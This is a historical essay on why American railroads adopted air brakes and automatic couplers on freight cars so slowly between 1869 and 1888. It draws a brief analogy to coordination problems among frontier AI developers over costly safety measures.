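# How American railroads were made to adopt air brakes and automatic couplers, and what the case implies for frontier AI safety

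## Freight trains and their crews before the safety devices

In the decades after the Civil War, small crews coupled and braked American freight trains by hand. Brakemen stood between cars to couple them and climbed along the roofs to tighten the brakes one car at a time. Two inventions eliminated most of this work between 1869 and 1910. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake lets the engineer brake every connected car at once, and if the pipe that carries air along the train loses pressure, the brakes apply automatically. The automatic coupler locks when two cars run together. American railroads settled on Eli Janney's design, in which iron knuckles hook into each other.

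Westinghouse patented his first air brake in April 1869 and Janney his coupler in April 1873, according to the patents reproduced in Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Congress did not require such equipment on interstate trains until the Safety Appliance Act of March 2, 1893, and the railroads took until 1900 to comply in full. For about twenty years, most freight crews worked without existing devices that could have kept brakemen off the roofs and out from between the cars. Adoption depended partly on mechanical improvements, because the early air brake could not stop a long freight train smoothly. It also depended on money, lawsuits, organized labor, technical standards and federal law, and on the order in which these took effect.

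Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a problem similar to the one railroad managers faced. Some safety measures take money or time, such as testing by outsiders before release, closer monitoring of a model in use, or a delay while testers finish their work. A developer that adopts them alone bears the whole burden and may fall behind a rival that does not, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its staff nor its customers. The railroads' problem was simpler in one respect, because anyone could see whether a coupler locked and count the fingers crews had lost, whereas people still argue about which AI safety measures work and how large the risks are.

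### Coupling by hand

Each end of a freight car had a drawbar, an iron bar with a socket in its outer face. Workers connected two cars with a long iron loop, called a link, and two pins. Each end of the link went into a socket, and a pin dropped through a hole in the top of the drawbar, through the link, and into a hole underneath. This link-and-pin coupler was cheap to make, and Linda Hall Library calls it the most common type in 1863, when work on the transcontinental railroad was starting.

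When two cars were coupled, one usually stood still, with a link already pinned into its drawbar, while the other rolled toward it. The brakeman stepped between them. The free end of the link sagged at about thirty degrees, too low to enter the opposite socket, so he lifted it, held it level as the cars closed, guided it in, and pulled his hand away before the drawbars met. Then he dropped in the second pin. Most companies required brakemen to lift the link with a short stick, but the average brakeman used his fingers, partly because it was quicker and partly because the other men would have laughed at him for using the stick.

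If a brakeman coupling cars was a fraction of a second late, the drawbars crushed his fingers or his hand. This was the usual coupling injury, and it seldom killed. The greater danger was that the cars would crush his body. Builders fixed heavy timbers called deadwoods to the ends of the cars to hold them twelve to fifteen inches apart, and a man standing between the cars depended on that space. But builders did not all put the timbers in the same place, so when two unlike cars met, the timbers could slide past each other and the space would close. A brakeman working fast at night might not notice what sort of car was coming at him.

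Uncoupling was also dangerous. The conductor usually did it, walking quickly beside a moving train in the dark. He held his lantern and the car with one hand and pulled with the other at a pin that often stuck. His boot could get caught in the angle between two rails where they crossed or ran close together.

*Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle 1999), a history of injured railroad workers in Iowa, reconstructs one coupling accident from court records. On September 9, 1868, Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old brakeman with five years of experience on the line, rode two freight cars down a grade at Ackley, Iowa, jumped off, and ran ahead to couple them to a mail car. The cars were rolling too fast, and their bumpers missed each other. The platforms collided, the end of a brake rod drove into his stomach, and he died eight months later.

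McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history for the Federal Railroad Administration, that lesser injuries were so common that people judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Makers of artificial limbs advertised in the trainmen's own magazines, and one New York firm listed dozens of railroads among its customers. Williams-Searle found a good deal of pride in these injuries in memoirs and testimony. A man was no longer a beginner once he had crushed his first finger, and many veterans took a request for safety equipment as a sign of weak nerves or poor skill. When a switchman named Frank Pieart asked for running boards on a yard engine at Atlantic, Iowa, the yardmaster laughed, and Pieart was killed later that day because the engine had none.

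It is hard to say how much of the brakemen's bravado was free choice. Company rules forbade coupling moving cars, but yardmasters allowed it and sometimes ordered it, and a brakeman who insisted on the rule would have had to argue with the man who gave him his work.

### Braking from the roof

A brakeman set the brake on a freight car by turning a handwheel on an upright staff at the end of the car. This wound a chain around the foot of the staff, pulling a rod that moved levers, which pressed iron shoes against the car's wheels. Each handwheel braked only its own car. A long train weighed 500 to 1,000 tons and generally carried three or four men to control it, so they had to go from roof to roof to set the brakes. In trials during the 1880s, a fifty-car train on hand brakes took about 800 feet to stop from 20 miles an hour and roughly half a mile from 40 miles an hour.

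Long descents were hardest for a crew. When a train of forty cars crossed a summit and started down a 1.5 percent grade, which drops about 79 feet per mile, the front cars gained speed while the rear ones were still climbing. The weight of the front cars jerked at the cars behind and could snap a weak coupling. Sometimes two or more couplings broke at once and left a middle section of the train running loose with nobody on it. The engineer then had to either slow down and be rammed by the loose cars or speed up and risk catching up to the train ahead.

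To prevent this, the brakemen had to start tightening the brakes before the train picked up speed, and set them on perhaps a third to a half of the cars. They then kept adjusting them, sometimes for an hour. If one or two brakes too many were set, the train crawled, and they released some. A brake set too hard made the wheels slide or overheat, and an overheated rim could crack, so they released that brake and set one on another car.

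To move between cars, a brakeman had to cross a gap of 27 to 30 inches, often in the dark, while the two roofs bobbed and swayed separately. Rain and snow froze on the roofs and on the brake gear. When a train ran at 20 miles an hour into a 30-mile-an-hour wind, he faced a 50-mile-an-hour wind, and on some days the men crawled. Some fell, and others struck bridges that were too low for a man standing on a car.

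More men died working on these roofs than coupling cars. In a 2001 article on the history of American workplace safety, Mark Aldrich of Smith College puts deaths in 1889 from falls and overhead obstructions at about 3.3 per thousand trainmen, against 1.7 from coupling. Together these made up well over half of all trainmen's deaths, which ran at 8.5 per thousand. But more men were maimed in coupling. In Massachusetts, where railroad commissioners kept unusually full records, 391 railroad employees were killed or injured in 1888, 154 of them while coupling cars. The air brake would therefore mainly save lives, while the automatic coupler would save fewer lives but prevent many hand injuries.

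### Freight and interchange

American railroads needed so many brakemen because they mainly carried freight. Aldrich attributes this to the country's vast distances and thin population. Light traffic and high wages also pushed the companies to economize on capital and labor, and they built their lines cheaply, with few signals. Freight work was more dangerous for crews than passenger work because it required men to go between moving cars and climb onto the roofs.

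In the early years a company carried freight only in its own cars. At a junction, workers moved the goods into the next company's cars. This kept each company's cars on its own tracks, but it was slow, and as long-distance trade grew, railroads that insisted on it lost business to more enterprising rivals. Companies began to let loaded cars run through to their destination over other companies' tracks. Railroad people called this interchange, and by the late 1880s a considerable share of the freight on any line traveled in cars the line did not own.

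A company that borrowed a freight car paid the owner three-quarters of a cent for each mile the car ran and nothing for the days it stood still, so it had little reason to return the car quickly. One boxcar that left Indianapolis late in 1886 stayed away for sixteen months. It went back and forth to Chicago with coal and wheat, then to Newport News, Virginia, and then around Georgia, South Carolina and Alabama, while its owners wrote letters begging for its return. Railroad men considered the case ordinary.

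Because railroads interchanged cars, almost any freight train a brakeman worked on mixed the cars of many owners. McDonald notes that many of those cars had nonstandard coupling gear and that few had handholds. A brakeman might work with several kinds of coupler in one shift, including some he had never handled.

Interchange also complicated any decision to buy safety equipment. If a company fitted its cars with new couplers or brakes, other companies' crews would use many of them, while its own crews would still handle whatever cars came in from elsewhere. The equipment was of little use on just a few cars. An automatic coupler locks by itself only with a matching one, and the air pipe has to run unbroken from the locomotive, so a car without a pipe cuts off the brakes on every car behind it. By the late 1880s the country had about a million freight cars, and a large share of them had to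 change together for the new devices to work properly.

Several organizations had some say in railroad safety. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the railroad officials in charge of cars, tested equipment and recommended common standards but could not impose them. The brotherhoods, the railroad workers' own organizations, grew up largely as mutual insurers when commercial insurers turned trainmen away as too great a risk, and later bargained and lobbied as unions. State railroad commissions had existed since the 1840s, but Aldrich judges that most had few powers and little influence on working conditions. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator that Congress created in 1887, at first collected and published figures and later oversaw the 1893 Act.

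### The first national count

Until the ICC started counting, the only accident figures for the whole country came from a trade paper, the *Railroad Gazette*. The paper counted collisions, derailments and similar train accidents, but left out men hurt while making up trains. Its totals for 1889, which McDonald reprints, were 370 employees killed and 939 injured.

In its first count, which covered the year to June 30, 1889, the ICC reported 1,972 railroad workers killed and 20,028 injured, according to Williams-Searle. That is more than five times the deaths and more than twenty times the injuries that the *Gazette* counted. The two twelve-month periods overlap only in part, but the difference in dates cannot explain a gap of that size. Most of it presumably comes from everyday accidents that the *Gazette* did not set out to count, such as hands caught between drawbars and falls from icy car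 roofs.

Sources differ on which jobs they count as "trainmen". Williams-Searle's figures include engineers, firemen, conductors and brakemen. One in 117 of these trainmen died at work during the year, and one in 12 was injured. Among all railroad employees, one in 35 was injured. If the trainmen's rates had stayed the same for ten years and applied equally to everyone, a man who worked that long would have had about a one in twelve chance of dying on the job and a better than even chance of being injured at least once. Brakemen probably faced more danger than the average trainman, since they did most of the coupling and roof work.

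Even these figures are probably too low. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and Williams-Searle thinks they grossly understated the injuries. They had reason to, since a recorded injury might help a worker who sued and a bad total might invite regulation. They also had the opportunity, because railroads followed no uniform practice in reporting accidents and Congress did not pass an Accident Reports Act until 1910, as McDonald points out. If a brakeman lost the end of a finger and came back for his next shift, the company may never have recorded the injury. Deaths were harder to leave out, so the count of 1,972 killed is probably more accurate than the count of 20,028 injured.

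## Why passenger trains got the new equipment and freight trains did not, 1869–1884

When the ICC first counted dead and injured railroad workers in 1889, passenger crews had been using air brakes for more than ten years, but most freight crews on the same lines still braked and coupled cars by hand. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman 1984) dates the end of the changeover on passenger trains to about 1877. The companies already trusted air brakes and automatic couplers on passenger trains but held back from buying them for freight cars, and historians disagree about why.

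### How the air brake works

In Westinghouse's first design, later called the straight-air brake, a steam-driven pump on the locomotive filled a tank with compressed air. A pipe ran from the tank under every car, with flexible hoses connecting the pipe between cars. Each car had a cylinder whose piston pulled on the old hand-brake rods. To stop, the engineer opened a valve that sent air through the pipe to the cylinders, and the pistons pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. To release the brakes, he let the air out. A passenger train with this brake stopped from 30 miles an hour in about 500 feet, while a train with hand brakes seldom stopped in less than 1,600.

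With this arrangement, every car's air brakes depended on air from the engine. If a coupling snapped and the hoses parted, the cars left behind lost their air brakes and rolled free until somebody reached the handwheels.

In the early 1870s Westinghouse reversed the system so that a fall in pressure applied the brakes. He gave each car its own small air tank, called a reservoir, and a triple valve, which links the pipe, the reservoir and the brake cylinder. The valve fills the reservoir, applies the brake and releases it.

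While the train runs, the pump keeps the pipe full of compressed air. The triple valve lets some of this air into the car's reservoir and leaves the brake cylinder open to the atmosphere, so the brake stays off. To stop the train, the engineer lets air out of the pipe. The pressure in the reservoir, now higher than in the pipe, pushes a piston inside the triple valve. The piston shuts the cylinder's outlet and opens a passage from the reservoir to the cylinder, and the stored air sets the brake. To release it, the engineer pumps the pipe back up. The piston returns, the cylinder empties, and the reservoir refills.

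When a train breaks apart, air escapes from the brake pipe just as it does when the engineer opens his valve, so the brakes come on in both halves. In May 1873 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, observed a test on the Pennsylvania Railroad in which the cars separated from their engine at 40 miles an hour on a downgrade and stopped by themselves in 323 feet. On a freight train, the same brake would have stopped the loose middle sections that crews feared on long descents.

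The automatic air brake had one serious fault on freight trains. The drop in pressure that applied the brakes started at the engine and took time to travel back, so the front cars braked first and the rear cars ran into them. This hardly mattered on a ten-car passenger train, but an emergency stop with fifty freight cars produced violent shocks. Westinghouse did not cure them until he introduced a quicker-acting valve in 1887.

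### How the knuckle coupler works

Janney's patent of April 1873, *Improvement in car-couplings* on Google Patents, describes three essential parts: a hook that swings on an upright pin, a fixed guard arm beside the hook that steers the other car's coupler into place, and a catch lever with a spring behind it. Railroad men came to call the hook the knuckle. It has a head that grips the hook on the other car and an arm that reaches back into the body of the coupler.

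At least one of the hooks has to be open before two cars meet. If both are closed, the cars only bump, so somebody has to open one beforehand. As the cars come together, the head of the other hook strikes the arm of the open one and pushes it into a recess, swinging the open hook shut. The catch lever gives way to let the arm pass, then the spring snaps the lever back and locks the arm in place. Nobody has to stand between the cars. To uncouple them, a worker pulls the lever.

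A second patent, from October 1874 (also on Google Patents), covers a stronger version with levers that a brakeman could work from the car's platform. Janney expected his coupler to meet the old kind for some time, so he built in a link on a sliding bolt that could connect the two. Railroads could then adopt his coupler gradually without leaving any cars unable to couple, but a brakeman joining a Janney coupler to an old one still had to go between the cars.

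### The gap

The earliest reliable national figures for brakes are the ICC's for 1889. That year, 7,706 of 8,079 passenger locomotives (95 percent) and 23,540 of 25,665 passenger cars (92 percent) had automatic air brakes. Some of the rest had the older straight-air brake. Less than 8 percent of the country's roughly one million freight cars had automatic brakes. (Usselman reports these counts but swaps the two passenger percentages.)

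With couplers, the split between passenger and freight equipment occurred within individual companies. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, a history of Janney's coupler, reports that J. D. Laing, a manager on the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway, agreed to test it in 1874, when other officials were turning inventors away. The results were good, and within four years the company had put it on 152 passenger cars, while its 5,000 freight cars kept the link and pin. The Pennsylvania Railroad, which controlled the Fort Wayne line, adopted the Janney coupler in 1876 for its passenger cars but not for its own 13,697 freight cars.

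Several differences between passenger and freight service might explain the gap in adoption. Passengers were customers, and the public worried about their safety before Westinghouse had a brake to sell. Concern for freight crews seems to have arisen later, once people could see that a remedy existed. There were also about forty freight cars for every passenger car, and passenger cars rarely left their owner's line. All of these differences favored equipping passenger trains first, so the gap alone cannot show which mattered most.

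### Money, injuries and speed

Fitting a million cars would be expensive. The economist Albert Fishlow, in a 1966 study of railroad productivity, puts the eventual cost of the brakes and couplers in the same range as the extra cost of laying steel rails instead of iron in the 1870s, which was more than $80 million. Railroad lobbyists who later opposed a federal law gave Congress a lower figure, $25 to $30 million, according to Invention & Technology.

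The companies could have found the money on either figure. They had spent as much on steel rails when they were much smaller, without any law requiring it. They also passed up the cheaper option of fitting brakes to new cars as they bought them. The freight fleet grew from over 800,000 cars in 1885 to over a million in 1889, but fewer than about 80,000 cars had automatic brakes by then. Even if all those brakes were on new cars, most new cars must have come without them. So the cost held companies back mainly because they expected little in return.

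Preventing injuries to trainmen would have saved a railroad little money, because injured men cost it little and it could hire others. This helps explain why companies protected passengers first, but not why some railroads fitted brakes to freight cars years before the rest. There is no sign that those railroads paid more for an injured brakeman than others did.

Air brakes might have paid better by letting freight trains run faster. A crew that can stop quickly can safely run faster, and a faster train needs fewer hours of wages and gets its cars back sooner. Fishlow thinks these savings were small. Freight cars spent only about 16 percent of their time in moving trains and the rest standing in yards, at loading platforms or in repair shops. Doubling the speed of every train would therefore have reduced the number of cars a railroad needed for the same work by less than 10 percent. Train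 crews' wages made up about 12 percent of operating expenses, so doubling the speed would also have saved about 6 percent of those expenses. But fast trains burned more coal and wore out track. Companies also could not count on dismissing brakemen. When Congress asked in the early 1890s whether the new equipment would allow smaller crews, supporters of the equipment gave no assurance that it would.

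All of those figures come from later records. In 1884 managers relied mostly on opinion, and Usselman found them arguing about the value of speed in both the trade papers and private letters.

### Patents

Patents held up couplers more than brakes. Several inventors offered rival brakes in the 1880s, some working by vacuum and others by chains, and Westinghouse sued those he thought had copied him. No rival seriously threatened his position. A railroad that wanted air brakes knew which kind to buy, though the supplier had little competition.

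A railroad that wanted automatic couplers had more than 900 patented designs to choose from in 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. If it picked the wrong one, it might have to remove it from every car a few years later. Invention & Technology reports that having so many choices slowed adoption, because the officials in charge of cars tended to put the matter aside for easier jobs. The Master Car Builders' Association raised the subject at its meetings and tabled it year after year, from soon after its founding in 1867 until 1885.

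License fees also mattered. Ezra Miller, whose coupler some railroads used on passenger cars before Janney's, charged $100 per car. The Pennsylvania refused to pay and chose Janney's cheaper coupler instead. At Miller's rate, licenses for its freight cars alone would have cost almost $1.4 million. Railroads had other reasons to be wary of patents. *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and Pipelines of Innovation* describes their fury over the "doctrine of savings", under which courts could make a company that infringed a patent pay the patent holder the amount the invention had saved it.

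Still, patents cannot be the main reason freight cars lacked the new equipment. By about 1890, about 10 percent of freight cars had automatic couplers and a slightly smaller share had air brakes. If the confusion of coupler designs had been the chief obstacle, air brakes should have been much more common than automatic couplers. When the owners of Janney's patent gave up part of their rights in 1888, so that any foundry could make a compatible coupler without paying them, railroads bought couplers hardly any faster.

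### What interchange did to the value of a brake

A railroad that bought air brakes for its freight cars got little for its money because railroads used one another's cars. Borrowers paid the same mileage fee whether or not a car had air brakes. On the owner's own line, trains often included other companies' cars that had no air pipe, and these cut off the air brakes on the cars behind them.

To estimate roughly how much this mattered, suppose a share *p* of freight cars has air brakes, the others have no air pipe, and the cars stand in random order. Air from the engine reaches only the cars ahead of the first one without a pipe. The chance that exactly *k* braked cars come before that car is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*), so the average number of working brakes in a long train is *p*/(1 − *p*).

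A car without air brakes cuts off the air to every car behind it. If half the cars have brakes and are coupled in random order, a fifty-car train would contain about twenty-five air brakes, but the engineer could use only one on average. The average rises to three if three-quarters of the cars have brakes, and to nine at 90 percent. At 8 percent, slightly above the actual share in 1889, the first car behind the engine would cut off the air in 92 trains out of 100.

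Most of the benefit therefore comes only after most cars have brakes. Raising the share from 40 to 50 percent adds a third of a working brake to the average train, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds five, although both steps equip the same number of cars and cost the same. Early buyers pay the full price and get almost no benefit until others follow. Suppose a company equips every car it owns, but a third of the cars on its line belong to railroads that have equipped none. Two-thirds of the cars in its trains then have brakes, but on average only two brakes per train work.

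Couplers had the same problem in a milder form. Two cars lock together automatically only if both have the new coupler, and the chance of that is *p*² when a share *p* of cars are equipped. With half the cars equipped, a quarter of couplings would be automatic. With 90 percent equipped, 81 percent would be, and a brakeman would still have to go between the cars for nearly one coupling in five.

Yard crews could have avoided much of this by putting all the cars with air brakes directly behind the engine, where every one of those brakes would work. In a fifty-car train with half its cars equipped, that would give the engineer twenty-five brakes, about as many as brakemen set by hand on a long descent. But yard crews normally arranged cars in the order they would be dropped off along the route. Sorting them by brakes as well meant extra switching, which took time and, with link-and-pin couplers,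 sent men between the cars more often.

Another way was to fit the unequipped cars with a plain pipe and hoses to carry air to the cars behind. This cost less than a full brake, but each car's owner had to agree to it, and an owner with no air-braked trains would have been paying to help other railroads. Interchange therefore made it more expensive and less beneficial for one company to go first, though still possible.

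Locomotives are a useful comparison because, unlike freight cars, they generally stayed on their owner's line. By 1890 more than half of all freight locomotives had air brakes, against less than a tenth of freight cars. Both ran in the same trains, for the same companies, with the same cheap labor. The comparison is imperfect, since a locomotive's brake is somewhat useful by itself and there were far fewer locomotives to fit. But we would expect this difference if companies were more willing to buy equipment that stayed on their own lines.

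### Did the delay make economic sense?

Fishlow argues that managers adopted steel rails quickly and safety devices slowly because they knew both well and could see which was worth more. To estimate the value of the safety devices, he imagined the railroads of 1910 without them and assumed that all trains, passenger and freight, would have run a third slower. The companies would have needed $4.9 million a year more for rolling stock and $113.7 million more for crews' wages, but would have saved $42 million on fuel. The net loss is about $77 million a year, enough to raise railroad rates by about 3 percent. By the same method, he found that steel rails saved about $479 million. He gives little weight to the interchange of cars between railroads, since many railroad systems were large enough to run mostly their own cars.

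Usselman grants that this may be right in hindsight, but objects that managers at the time did not know it. His evidence includes letters in which three officials of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, Godfrey Rhodes, Harlan Stone and T. J. Potter, discussed air brakes for freight cars between May and July 1884. Rhodes collected testimony from many of his subordinates. Usselman concludes from these letters, and from managers' public statements, that managers did not fully understand how the brake would affect their costs. He also thinks that interchange took away their usual freedom to act alone. A company could try a new locomotive or rail on its own judgment, but it would gain little from a freight-car brake unless other companies bought the same one. Most railroads equipped their freight cars only after they had worked out ways to make such decisions together.

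Fishlow's figures do not quite prove his case. A saving much smaller than that from steel rails can still be worth having, and $77 million a year is close to his estimate of the whole cost of installing the devices. Some of that saving came from passenger trains, and traffic was far heavier in 1910 than in 1884, so the return in the 1880s would have been a good deal lower. His estimate also assumes that every train had the equipment. A single company deciding in 1884 would have received only a fraction of the benefit, so it could sensibly refuse even if the railroads as a whole stood to gain. Fishlow's calculation does not separate the return to one company from the return to all of them.

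Usselman's account also has a difficulty, because railroads were good at acting together when they wanted to. *Interchanging Parts* (Glock 2024), a study of cooperation among railroads, gives two famous examples. On November 18, 1883, the companies replaced their many local times with standard time zones. Over two days in 1886, the southern railroads changed the width of 13,000 miles of track to match the North's. There were more than 1,100 companies in 1880, so neither change can have been easy to arrange. The Master Car Builders' Association also had a working system for inspecting cars at junctions, so that a railroad did not pay for damage another had done.

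But these agreements brought the companies more traffic, or saved them confusion and disputes, as soon as they took effect. A company that agreed to buy brakes would have to spend money on every car and then wait for hundreds of others to do the same, and the railroads had no way to hold a reluctant company to such an expensive promise. Invention & Technology says of couplers that everybody was apparently "waiting for everyone else to act".

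### The western railroads

The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific were exceptions, and were putting air brakes on freight cars by the mid-1880s. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had them on 75 to 80 percent of its freight cars, according to source notes posted on a Stanford University site for the history *Railroaded*.

Fishlow takes these railroads as evidence for his view. They crossed mountains, where hand brakes were slow and dangerous, so the air brake was worth more to them than to a company on the plains. They bought it without a law requiring it. Usselman points out that several of the western companies had common owners, which made it easier for them to equip their cars at the same time. They also exchanged fewer cars with other railroads. In the model, a railroad that owns nine of every ten cars in its trains can put working brakes on those nine without waiting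 for any other company. Western trains were also fairly short and light, which reduced the shocks.

The western railroads therefore had more to gain and fewer obstacles, and we cannot tell from their example alone which mattered more. The Pennsylvania is a better test of how much steep grades mattered. Its main line came down the eastern slope of the Alleghenies on a long grade that often fell more than 100 feet per mile (about 1.9 percent), steeper than the 1.5 percent grades that gave freight crews so much trouble. The railroad had used air brakes on passenger trains there since 1869, and nobody in the industry knew better what they could do on a hill. But it exchanged freight cars with railroads all over the East, and in the early 1880s the only freight cars it bought air brakes for were those that carried livestock, a valuable cargo. Steep grades were apparently not enough reason to equip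 the rest.

Other freight cars that got air brakes early also tended to carry goods that needed to move quickly, and to travel with cars that already had the brakes. In the early 1870s the Central Pacific sometimes attached cars of fruit, salmon and silk to its passenger trains. The Union Pacific, which carried the traffic farther east, by then required air brakes on every car in a passenger train, according to notes at Stanford University. It could insist because it controlled the next stretch of track and because the shippers wanted passenger-train speed. No company had refused cars without air brakes on ordinary freight trains. So few cars in the country had them that a company that did so would have turned away most of its business.

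## Trials and a voluntary standard, 1884–1888

By 1884 American railroads trusted the air brake on passenger trains, and there were more patented couplers than anyone could try, but the Master Car Builders' Association had not chosen a brake or coupler for freight cars. Over the next four years its committees tested both. They twice declined to recommend a freight brake, then in 1888 listed the conditions one should meet. They also chose the Janney shape as the standard coupler. These decisions did not require any company to buy the equipment, and few did.

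### From postponing to testing

Godfrey Rhodes, the Burlington official who had collected his subordinates' opinions of air brakes, became chairman of the association's brake committee in late 1884. Until then, railroads had each tried air brakes on freight trains informally. In May 1884 an experimental train crossed southern Nebraska at an average of about 27 miles an hour. According to a newspaper report on History Nebraska's website, the officials aboard called the trial a decided success, apart from a little jerking on downgrades. Railroads that used the brakes regularly had more complaints. In the Burlington's files, Usselman found letters about shocks from managers of the Union Pacific, the Southern Pacific and the Santa Fe.

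The committee's first report, in 1885, described four types of brake: air, electric, friction and buffer. Buffer brakes used the push of the cars against each other as the train slowed. Choosing among the four would take an elaborate series of comparative trials, which the committee told members it could not run with its own resources, according to Prout's *A Life of George Westinghouse* (1922).

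The Chicago, Burlington and Quincy provided the track at Burlington, Iowa. The committee invited any inventor with a train brake to fit it to fifty freight cars and bring them there. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa railroad commissioner who was campaigning for safety laws, attended the trials in both years. In his memoir, *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903), he recalls a further announcement that no railroad would buy a brake the committee had not tested. If he is right, the association had a good deal of power over inventors even though it had none over its own members.

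### The first trials, 1886

The trials began on May 29, 1886, with five competitors. Three brought buffer brakes, the Eames company brought a vacuum brake, and Westinghouse brought his automatic air brake. The committee insisted on fifty-car trains because new, larger engines could pull that many. Coffin recalls that the passenger brake worked well enough on freight trains of up to about thirty cars.

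An instrument car and a caboose followed the fifty boxcars, and the testers recorded the shock at the end of the train from the caboose. Gamlen (2020), in *Waycar as test lab*, a post to a railroad history mailing list, describes the device they used, a wooden trough 14 feet long, screwed to the caboose, with an iron weight of about 16 pounds lying in it. The farther the weight slid during a stop, the worse the shock. Another instrument, in the twenty-sixth car, recorded speed, time, distance and the pressure on the brake beams.

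Besides emergency stops, the trials included a test in which the crew deliberately parted a moving train of twenty-five cars between the thirteenth and fourteenth. According to an account of the trials reprinted by Menrva Books (2012), only trains with Westinghouse or Eames brakes could attempt this. On one Eames run, because of a misunderstanding of orders, the engineer did not hold the brakes off the front half, and the rear half ran into it, damaging two cars. The competitors' engineers most dreaded a two-mile descent with fifty cars, half of them loaded. They had to pass the starting post at 20 miles an hour, slow to 15, and hold that speed to the bottom.

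The buffer brakes failed quickly because shorter stops produced more violent shocks. Westinghouse's brake did well in ordinary stops, and the long delays people had expected in releasing it and refilling its reservoirs did not matter in practice. But it also produced violent shocks in emergency stops.

The shocks occurred because air took time to drain forward to the engine, so the rear cars braked late and ran into the braking cars ahead. The brake on the fiftieth car took about 20 seconds to apply fully, and at 20 miles an hour a freely rolling car covers nearly 590 feet in that time. The committee concluded that no existing brake was fit to be the standard for freight trains, and invited the makers to return the next spring.

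### The second trials, 1887

In March 1887 Westinghouse patented a "quick-action" triple valve. When the pressure in the brake pipe began to drop sharply, the valve on each car let air from the pipe into that car's brake cylinder. This lowered the pressure at the next car, whose valve then opened too, so the signal to brake no longer depended on air draining all the way to the engine. The air from the pipe also added to the force of the brake. The braking delay on the last car fell from about 20 seconds to about six.

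Westinghouse's staff had no chance to try the valve on fifty cars before the trials resumed in May, and they arrived expecting to win. The train stopped in a much shorter distance than in 1886, but the shocks at the rear were even worse. Each brake now gripped so hard that the front cars slowed abruptly before the brakes on the rear cars took hold. Prout reports that the shocks threw observers the length of the rear car and broke at least one leg.

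Westinghouse had brought a second arrangement, in which electric valves at four points along the train let the air out at the same moment. A competitor named Carpenter also used electric valves on an air brake. His stops were close to perfect until the last one of the trials, when a wire broke and the brake failed completely. The committee nevertheless reported that the best type of brake for long freight trains was an air brake with electrically operated valves. It asked for further study of the valves' reliability and again declined to recommend any particular brake.

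Westinghouse did not trust electric brakes on freight cars, mainly because railroads interchanged the cars. "A freight car has no father or mother," he used to say. Cars traveled across the continent and stood for weeks on remote sidings, and the electrical equipment of the time could not survive such neglect.

### The repair

Westinghouse went back to Pittsburgh and within about three months had a brake that worked without electricity. He widened the brake pipe and hoses from one inch to one and a quarter so that a fall in pressure traveled along them faster. He also rebuilt the quick-action valve to reduce its internal friction. Like the valve that failed in May, the new one vented air from the pipe on each car, but the signal now reached the last car in about two and a half seconds.

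The delays in this table are from Prout, and the rolling distances follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Version of the brake | Delay on the last car | Distance a free car rolls in that time at 20 mph | Emergency stop with fifty cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain automatic, 1886 | 20 seconds | about 590 feet | Violent shocks |
| First quick-action valve, May 1887 | 6 seconds | about 180 feet | Shorter stops, worse shocks |
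| Rebuilt valve and wider pipe, autumn 1887 | 2.5 seconds | about 75 feet | No damaging shock |

From October to December 1887, Westinghouse sent the fifty-car train to about a dozen cities, where hundreds of railroad officials and reporters watched it stop. Prout's biography is admiring, but it includes a letter from Rhodes, whose committee had twice declined to recommend the brake. Rhodes recalled that a stop did not jar the fiftieth car enough to upset a glass of water.

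The empty train stopped from 20 miles an hour in 200 feet or less, about a quarter of the distance that a fifty-car train needed with hand brakes. A newspaper report from November 1887, reproduced by ExplorePAHistory, describes similar stops on a Cleveland railroad known as the Bee Line, which had just built twenty-five freight cars with the new brake. Its train stopped several times from 20 miles an hour in half a dozen car lengths.

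The figures for 40 miles an hour are less certain. Coffin, who saw a demonstration at Burlington in September, remembered the train stopping within 500 feet on a steep downgrade. Prout quotes an editorial from the time that reported a stop from that speed on a 1 percent grade in less than half the train's length, which would be roughly 900 feet if each car took up 35 to 40 feet of track. Since doubling speed roughly quadruples stopping distance, a brake that needed the full 200 feet at 20 miles an hour would need about 800 at 40. Coffin's figure may therefore be too low, but even 900 feet is about a third of the half mile that hand brakes needed.

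### The conditions of 1888

In June 1888 Rhodes's committee told the association that an efficient freight brake was now on the market. It had run no more trials of its own and relied on the public demonstrations, which many members had attended. It did not name Westinghouse's brake as the standard. Instead it listed what any freight brake should do:

- stop fifty empty cars from 20 miles an hour on level track within 200 feet;
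- work on a fifty-car train without shock;
- hold fifty cars at 15 miles an hour down a 1 percent grade, never more than five miles an hour faster or slower;
- let the engineer control the whole train without help from the brakemen or conductor.

This was largely a performance standard, which set the required results and left most of the design to the maker. One condition favored Westinghouse by requiring every brake to have hoses that would connect with his, but a brake that could not connect with those already in use would have been nearly useless on cars exchanged between railroads. Westinghouse's brake already met every condition comfortably, and the committee had presumably written the conditions with that brake's performance in mind.

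The conditions still left room for competitors. Westinghouse had patented a valve that vented the pipe into the brake cylinder but had neglected to claim the simpler method of venting it into the open air. Another company built a good business on the unclaimed method. Makers also had to meet the limits in practice. In May 1893 the Railroad Gazette reported that a newer firm's brake had produced shocks nearly double the committee's limit in trials at West Albany, New York. Brakes with the same model of valve had failed to release in two earlier trials.

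### Choosing a coupler

The association had more difficulty with couplers because there were so many designs. In September 1885 it tried forty-two of them at Buffalo, New York, and picked twelve for trial in regular service. At the convention in June 1886, the committee in charge recommended only seven of the twelve. The only reason it gave for dropping the other five was that the service trials were still incomplete, and members protested that, if so, it should not have singled any out. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* describes an animated debate that left the question open.

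The committee doubted that a company would be justified in fitting any automatic coupler to its cars, because other companies would go on using different couplers and the mixture would increase the danger to trainmen. It advised that the safest course was to keep the old style of coupling and make the drawbars and deadwoods uniform.

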